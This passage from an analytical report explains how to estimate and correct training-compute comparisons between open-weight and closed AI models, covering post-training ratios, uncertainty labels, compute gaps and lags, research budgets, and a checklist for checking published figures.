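The low value for DeepSeek-V3.2 assumes that "cost" meant chip-hours and that RL ran at a third of pretraining's utilisation. The range in the last row is wide because other developers' disclosures differ so much, and because a large new base model can lower r even while RL compute grows.

For GPT-5, combining the ranges for pretraining and r gives a total of roughly 1.8e25 to 1.7e26 FLOP, with a middle value of 5e25. An analyst should publish all three numbers, the range for r, and a note that the totals cover only the final run. Publishing only the middle value would imply that the total is known much more precisely than it is outside OpenAI.

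### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI uses three main labels to show how uncertain its estimates are, each based on a 90 percent interval. A "confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The label describes the most uncertain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more accurate than the label implies. Some models, such as GPT-5.5 (labeled "likely"), have a label but no compute estimate, so the label gives no information about their compute.

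Dividing one estimate by another adds the uncertainty of both. With independent errors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale around the recorded values, the 90 percent intervals for a ratio are:

| Labels of the two estimates | Ratio is within a factor of |
|---|---|
| Confident and confident | 5 |
| Confident and likely | 13 |
| Likely and likely | 26 |
| Confident and speculative | 37 |
| Likely and speculative | 62 |
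| Speculative and speculative | about 130 |

GPT-5's 6.6e25 FLOP is 11 times the 5.8e24 listed for Kimi K2.5, a figure labeled "likely". Taken literally, the labels imply a true ratio between 0.2 and 700 and about a five-in-six chance that GPT-5 used more compute. The real uncertainty is smaller, because Moonshot has published Kimi K2.5's active parameters and enough about its data to count most of the tokens. Analysts should use the labels only when they can't work out a range from the inputs.

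The intervals also don't reliably show whether a stage was omitted. If RL used as much compute as pretraining, a "confident" figure that covers only pretraining is half the true total. That is within the label's factor of 3, so the interval wouldn't reveal the omission. But omitting a stage always makes the figure too low, so averaging over many models won't remove the error.

### The shortest useful disclosure

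Developers could remove most of this guesswork without publishing their methods. If they already give active parameters and pretraining tokens, four more numbers would be enough:

- **Rollout tokens:** how many the model generated during RL, and how many it trained on.
- **Generated tokens:** how much synthetic data models wrote for training, including discarded text, with the generator's active parameters.
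- **Chip-hours by stage:** the time used for pretraining, SFT, RL and data generation, with the type of chip.
- **Development multiplier:** all chip-hours used on the model family divided by those used for its final runs.

The number of rollout tokens matters most for estimating r. Knowing it would narrow GPT-5's twentyfold range to a factor of 1.5, the difference between 8N and 12N per token, plus any corrections for attention or large judges. Chip-hours provide a check on the token counts and show how much chip time RL's low utilisation adds. The multiplier, which is 5.6 for Olmo 3 if the numerator includes final runs, would account for the compute used in experiments without giving details of any of them.

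A developer that wants to keep its model's size secret could still publish the number of rollout tokens per pretraining token, which is enough for an outsider to calculate RL's contribution to r.

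## Correcting a comparison between open-weight and closed models

Leaving out post-training compute distorts the ratio between two models' totals only if post-training added a different percentage to each model's pretraining compute. Suppose a closed model took ten times as much pretraining compute as an open-weight one, and post-training added 40 percent to each. The totals still differ by a factor of ten.

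### The error in a compute gap

A compute gap is a closed model's training compute divided by that of an open-weight model at the same date. Each model's total is its pretraining compute multiplied by (1 + r), so dividing one total by the other gives:

**full gap = pretraining gap × (1 + r closed) ÷ (1 + r open)**

If r is 1 for the closed model and 0.1 for the open-weight one, the correction factor is 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8, so a tenfold gap in pretraining compute becomes a gap of about 18-fold in total compute. If the values of r are reversed, the factor is 0.55, and the same tenfold gap shrinks to 5.5-fold.

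| Correction | r open = 0.1 | r open = 0.4 | r open = 1 | r open = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r closed = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| r closed = 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| r closed = 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| r closed = 3 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An analyst who knows only one of the two ratios can still limit the correction on one side. The closed model's ratio sets the maximum, 1 + r closed, and the open model's ratio sets the minimum, 1 ÷ (1 + r open). If a closed developer reports that post-training took 30 percent as much compute as pretraining, the full gap is at most 1.3 times the pretraining gap.

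For most pairs of recent models, both values are guesses. This report earlier suggested a range of 0.05 to 3 for an undisclosed closed flagship, with a middle value of 0.4. A reasonable range for a large open-weight model might be 0.03 to 0.4, with a middle value of 0.1. The middle values then give a correction of 1.3, and the full ranges give corrections from 0.75 to 3.9. The corrections extend further above 1.3 than below it because so little is known about closed developers' RL.

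Both ratios also have to use the same boundary and unit. For Olmo 3, r in chip-hours is 0.10 for the final runs and 5.9 when data generation and experiments are included. Comparing one model's final run with another's development total could therefore produce a sixfold gap between two identical projects.

Dividing logarithms converts the correction to months of growth:

**months = 12 × ln(correction) ÷ ln(annual growth)**

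Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. At fivefold growth, a 1.8-fold correction equals about 4.5 months of growth, with a range of 4.0 to 5.2 months across the interval.

That growth rate describes the models with the most compute, which are not always the best ones. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Tripling in two and a half years is growth of only 1.55 times a year. At that rate, the same correction equals 16 months of growth. A conversion to months means little unless the analyst states the growth rate and the models it describes.

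### Why a lag can move the other way

A compute lag is the time since a closed model first used as much compute as a given open-weight model. That closed model may be years old, and its r was probably small. According to Epoch AI, most language models took about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training compute until reasoning methods arrived around September 2024. Leaving out post-training compute therefore removes little from the old closed model's total and possibly a lot from the new open-weight model's, which makes the lag look too long.

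Suppose closed developers' pretraining compute grows fivefold a year, and r is 0.4 for a new open-weight model, 1 for a new closed model and 0.01 for an older closed model.

| | Pretraining only | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| New open-weight model | 1e25 FLOP | 1.4e25 FLOP |
| New closed model | 1e26 FLOP | 2e26 FLOP |
| Closed model from 17 months earlier | 1e25 FLOP | 1.01e25 FLOP |
| Compute gap | 10 | 14 |
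| Compute lag | 17 months | about 15 months |

Pretraining figures understate the gap and overstate the lag for the same pair of developers. An analyst who corrected the gap to 14-fold but converted it at fivefold annual growth would get a lag of 20 months. That is too long, because the closed developers' total compute grew faster than their pretraining compute. Total compute rose from 1.01e25 to 2e26 FLOP in 17 months, or about eightfold a year. At that rate, a 14-fold gap corresponds to a lag of about 15 months.

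Growth rates fitted to pretraining figures have the same bias whenever r is rising. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates a trend of 4.6 times a year from data that count a base model and its post-trained versions, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as one model. These data can easily miss RL that a developer adds to an existing base. If r rose from 0.01 to 1 over six years while pretraining compute grew fivefold a year, the total would grow 5.6-fold a year. If the same rise took two years, the total would grow sevenfold a year. The bias is therefore larger for recent trends than for long ones. It disappears once RL and pretraining compute grow at the same rate, although the error in each model's total remains.

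### Figures that count different stages

The gap formula assumes that both published figures cover pretraining alone. If the closed figure already includes RL and the open-weight one doesn't, the correction becomes:

**full gap = published gap ÷ (1 + r open)**

This kind of mixed comparison always overstates the full gap, and overstates the pretraining gap by a factor of 1 + r_closed.

The mismatch arises partly because the estimates use different kinds of evidence. In Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, the figures for the open-weight models Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B come from parameter and token counts, so they include only the stages whose tokens the analyst counted. The figure for GPT-4 comes from its chips and training time, and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from remarks about its cost. Estimates based on chips or cost can include post-training even if the analyst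 didn't choose to include it.

Analysts can often work out what an entry covers by recalculating it. The table compares Epoch AI's 2026 figures for eight open-weight models with the results of the pretraining formula. For models built on an earlier base, the calculation includes the base's pretraining and any continued pretraining, such as the roughly 15 trillion extra tokens used for *Kimi K2.5*.

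| Model | Listed FLOP | Pretraining formula | Apparent allowance for later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 3.3e24 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4.0e24 | 3.3e24 | About 20% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (July 2025) | 4.8e24 | 4.8e24 | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2e24 | 3.0e24 | About 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2e24 | 3.5e24 | About 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4e24 | 4.4e24 | None |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8e24 | 5.9e24 | None |
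| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7e24 | 9.7e24 | None |

Five of the eight entries, including the two newest, appear to count only pretraining. The other three include rough estimates of later training compute. DeepSeek's chip-hours for the original R1 suggest that its later training took about 2 percent as much compute as pretraining, although the May 2025 version had some further training.

The fine-tuning and estimation-method fields in Epoch AI's database can resolve some cases without recalculation, so an analyst should check both first. An empty fine-tuning field is ambiguous, because the developer may have done little post-training or may not have disclosed it.

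GPT-5's entry of 6.6e25 FLOP probably includes RL, since Epoch AI's original estimate did. Grok 4's entry is harder to interpret because Epoch AI doesn't say how much of its estimate is RL. Grok 3 is listed at 4.6e26 FLOP and Grok 4 at 5.0e26. If both had the same amount of pretraining, Grok 4's r could be only about 0.09. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's description of RL "at pretraining scale".

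It is unclear whether Grok 4's listed compute includes RL, and this makes a large difference to the comparison. The listed compute for Grok 4 is 52 times that for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assuming r is 0.5 for Grok 4 and 0.1 for V4-Pro, the full gap is 47 times if Grok 4's figure already includes RL, and 70 times if it covers only pretraining.

### Llama 3.1 and the closed models of 2024

Counting post-training, reinforcement-learning and synthetic-data compute used to matter little when comparing open and closed models, as a comparison from 2024 shows. In November 2024, TIME reported on an Epoch AI study of hundreds of models released since 2018, which found that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, gives the study's range as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In one of the study's examples,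 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

Those lags are in capability, but the researchers also examined training compute. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8e25 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0e25. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the largest closed model on the list had therefore used only about 1.3 times as much training compute as the largest open-weight one.

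The lag is correctly either 16 months or seven months, depending on which model the analyst starts from. It took 16 months for an open-weight model, Llama 3.1, to exceed GPT-4's compute. But Llama 3.1 used 80 percent more compute than GPT-4. The first closed model to use as much as Llama 3.1 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had announced only seven months earlier.

Post-training hardly changes these results. With r at about 0.01 on each side, the corrections cancel. If r was 0.02 for Llama and zero for Gemini, the correction would amount to less than five days of growth at a fivefold rate a year. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from chips and Llama's from tokens, but this also makes little difference because the stages that a token count could miss were small.

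The figure for Gemini is a much larger source of error. Epoch AI based it partly on benchmark scores and labels it "low-precision". If it is a third too high, Llama 3.1 used about as much compute as Gemini.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5

By 2026, the corrections are large enough to matter, but other problems with the comparison have grown too. The newest open-weight model for which Epoch AI lists a compute figure is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026. The newest closed model from a US developer with a figure is GPT-5, from August 2025. The table shows the compute gap between these two models under different assumptions, using the middle value of r estimated earlier for GPT-5.

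| What is counted | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as listed | 6.6e25 | 9.7e24 | 6.8 |
| Pretraining only, with r = 0.45 for GPT-5 | 4.6e25 | 9.7e24 | 4.7 |
| Final run, with r = 0.1 for V4-Pro | 6.6e25 | 1.07e25 | 6.2 |
| Final run, with r = 0.4 for V4-Pro | 6.6e25 | 1.36e25 | 4.9 |

The listed gap is larger than any of the consistent gaps. An analyst who assumed that both figures covered only pretraining would correct it in the wrong direction, to 9.0, and count GPT-5's RL twice.

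Uncertainty about GPT-5's compute affects the comparison more than these corrections do. The earlier estimate of its total ranges from 1.8e25 to 1.7e26 FLOP, which gives a gap of 1.7 to 16 times if r is 0.1 for V4-Pro.

A gap should also compare models from the same time, but GPT-5 was more than eight months old when DeepSeek released V4-Pro. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 the day before, but the compute cell for GPT-5.5 is blank. If the compute of OpenAI's flagships grew by a factor of 5 a year, the gap in April 2026 was about 19-fold. If it grew by a factor of 1.55 a year, the gap was about 8-fold. The age of the closed model could therefore distort the result more than post-training does.

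The choice of open-weight model also matters. V4-Pro is among the newest, but it took only a quarter as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which is still the largest released open-weight model on Epoch AI's two lists. GPT-5 used only 1.7 times as much compute as Llama. Comparing the largest models shows the most compute anyone has put into an open release, while comparing recent leading models is more relevant to current competition.

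V4-Pro's compute lag is about 37 months, because GPT-4 was the first closed model on the list to use at least 9.7e24 FLOP. Including post-training with an r of 0.1 or 0.4 doesn't change the lag, since V4-Pro's total would still be below GPT-4's. If r exceeded 1.2, V4-Pro's total would pass GPT-4's, and the lag would drop to about 29 months because the next larger closed models on the list date from late 2023. The lag moves in steps like this when it is based on individual models. A fitted trend would reduce it smoothly, by up to two and a half months for an r of 0.4.

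The gap in capability is much smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of only four months on its capability index. Omitted post-training can't plausibly explain most of this mismatch, because V4-Pro would have needed an r of 5.8, as high as the top of the range for Composer 2.5, to match even GPT-5's listed compute. More efficient methods and training on other models' outputs are more likely explanations.

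### Comparing research budgets

The gap changes again if it includes experiments and failed runs. Few developers publish enough information to count those in FLOP, but Denain and Wu compiled spending figures that allow a comparison in dollars between OpenAI and two Chinese companies that release open-weight models.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai | OpenAI ÷ MiniMax | OpenAI ÷ Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
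| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million | 15 | 18 |
| All research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million | 35 | 23 |

Counting all research compute, rather than only final runs, multiplies OpenAI's gap with MiniMax by 2.4 and its gap with Z.ai by 1.3. OpenAI's research compute cost 10.4 times as much as its final runs, compared with 4.4 times for MiniMax and 8.1 times for Z.ai. Each correction is OpenAI's multiple divided by the other company's.

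The table probably understates the budget gap substantially, because it compares OpenAI's 2024 spending with Chinese companies' figures that run into 2025, when OpenAI probably spent much more. Adding a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 spending to three quarters of the $9 billion projected for 2025 gives $8 billion for MiniMax's period, or 57 times MiniMax's spending. Adding half of each gives $7 billion for Z.ai's period, or 32 times Z.ai's spending.

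The budget gap also depends on which total is used for OpenAI. The reported amounts add up to $4 billion, but Epoch AI gets $5 billion by assuming that OpenAI writes off research equipment over two years, then counting the full cost. With the lower total, OpenAI's research spending was 28 times MiniMax's and 19 times Z.ai's. Including experiments would then widen the gap with MiniMax by a factor of 1.9 and leave the gap with Z.ai almost unchanged.

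GPT-4.5 accounts for most of OpenAI's final-run spending. It cost about $390 million if we take the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size, duration and chip price. The other final runs would then have cost roughly $90 million together, or about three times as much as MiniMax's. Total research spending depends much less on one decision to train a very large model, so it is the better measure of what a developer could afford.

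For MiniMax, the correction also depends on whether the final runs include its Hailuo video models, which are closed products and don't belong in a strict comparison of open-weight language models. Leaving them out of the final runs, while still counting the research spending on them, lowers the correction from 2.4 to 1.3.

These dollar ratios need a further adjustment before they can be used as FLOP ratios. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs at all three companies, OpenAI's total would fall from 10.4 times its final runs to 5.7 times, and MiniMax's from 4.4 times to 2.7 times. The correction for MiniMax would fall from 2.4 to 2.1. A company that ran its experiments at higher utilisation than the others would get more FLOP from the same budget.

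### Whether the omitted compute favours closed developers

The budgets are the best evidence that omitted compute widens the gap, because a company with more money for chips can run more RL and more experiments. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those totals include the cost of serving users, so research compute may be growing at a different rate. But followers will probably fall further behind in what they can afford to try unless they can roughly triple their own budgets each year.

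But a larger budget doesn't necessarily mean a higher r. A closed developer can put the extra money into pretraining, which raises the measured gap and leaves less to correct. Grok 4.5 may be an example, since its developers trained a large new base model instead of adding more RL to Kimi K2.5. The case for a higher r for closed models rests mainly on xAI's statement about Grok 4, Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-5 and DeepSeek's view that open developers underinvest in post-training. Together these suggest a modest correction. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the middle estimates of r are 1.45 and 1.1 respectively, which gives a correction factor of about 1.3.

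A correction can also be very large. Cursor's Composer 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 share a base model, so the ratio of their compute is 1 if only the original pretraining is counted. Composer's total compute may be 6.7 times as large as Kimi's. Because Composer is closed, including its later training widens the gap between open-weight and closed models, even though an open-weight developer supplied the base.

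The same approach could narrow the gap if a developer released the resulting weights. If an open-weight model had an r of 3.3, the middle estimate for Composer 2.5, and a closed model had an r of 0.4, the correction would be 0.33, and a pretraining gap of 10 would shrink to about 3. No developer of a large open-weight model has reported such a ratio, but most publish too little for outsiders to rule it out. An analyst who sets a missing r to zero for these models is therefore assuming that compute beyond pretraining does not narrow the gap.

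*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which frontier training compute grows about 2.5 times a year. The cost of matching earlier frontier models through heavy post-training on open bases, using RL and distillation, falls from tens of millions of dollars towards a few million. The ratio of frontier training cost to the cost of catching up this way rises from about 40 to between 1,000 and 10,000 by 2030. In this projection, open-weight developers could keep up in many everyday uses even as the compute gap grows enormously.

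Borrowed findings suggest a narrower gap, but this argument is more complicated. A follower benefits from experiments that others ran, so its own development compute understates the research behind its model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tries to measure some of this research. It identifies innovations used in five leading open models. For each one, it adds up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. The compute was negligible for some innovations, and for others the papers gave too little information to estimate it.

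Adding the compute used for published research to the open-weight side alone would be a mistake, because closed developers can read the same papers. Adding the same amount to both sides moves the ratio between them towards 1, but only slightly unless that amount is large compared with the leader's own compute. The count also covers only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and anything a company kept secret.

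Distillation is different because it can benefit mainly one side. If each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly extracted from Claude contained 2,000 generated tokens, and Claude had 100 billion active parameters, producing them took about 5e21 FLOP. That is roughly 0.25 percent of the 2.1e24 FLOP that MiniMax used for continued pretraining before M1. The exchanges could have been worth far more to MiniMax than the compute used to generate them, since Claude's answers reflected years of Anthropic's research. Counting that compute would barely change the gap, and there is no standard method for dividing up the research behind the answers.

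The available capability estimates are consistent with borrowing and efficiency offsetting much of the difference in resources. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the leading US companies have vastly more resources for training and research, yet open models have stayed closer to them than many experts expected, with a steady gap of about six months. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag of six to seven months in October 2026. A steady lag doesn't show that the compute gap is steady, because followers may be making up for a widening gap by copying more or using compute more efficiently.

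For the final training runs of 2025's reasoning models, leaving out post-training compute probably made the gap between open-weight and closed models look somewhat smaller than it was. Comparisons that use Epoch AI's listed figures often overstate the gap instead, because the figures for closed models may already include RL while those for the newest open-weight models don't. Counting experiments as well as final runs makes a wider gap even more likely, but the evidence comes from only three companies, and one of them, Z.ai, may show almost no change.

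### Checking a published gap

A reader can test most published comparisons with the following steps:

1. **Check the models and dates.** For a gap, both models should be current at the same date. Note whether the comparison uses the largest models or the best ones.
2. **Recalculate each figure.** Multiply active parameters by pretraining tokens and by six. A close match usually means that the figure leaves out post-training. If the figure is higher, look for a reason before treating the excess as RL.
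3. **Find out how the analyst estimated the closed model.** Chip-hours and costs may include several stages. Leave out a figure inferred from benchmark scores if the comparison is about efficiency.
4. **Choose one boundary and one unit.** Include synthetic data or experiments for both models or for neither, and convert chip-hours to FLOP before calculating r.
5. **Give each model a low, middle and high r.** A developer's silence is no reason to enter zero.
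6. **Use the right correction.** If both figures cover only pretraining, multiply the gap by (1 + r closed) ÷ (1 + r open). If the closed figure already includes RL, divide by (1 + r open) only. If both include it, make no correction.
7. **Treat a lag separately.** Use the r of the older closed model, and check whether the corrected total actually passes another model on the list.
8. **State the growth rate behind any figure in months.** Use a rate for total compute if the gap includes post-training.
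9. **Compare the correction with the other errors.** If the closed model's compute is uncertain by a factor of three, a correction of 1.3 can't show whether the gap has widened or narrowed.
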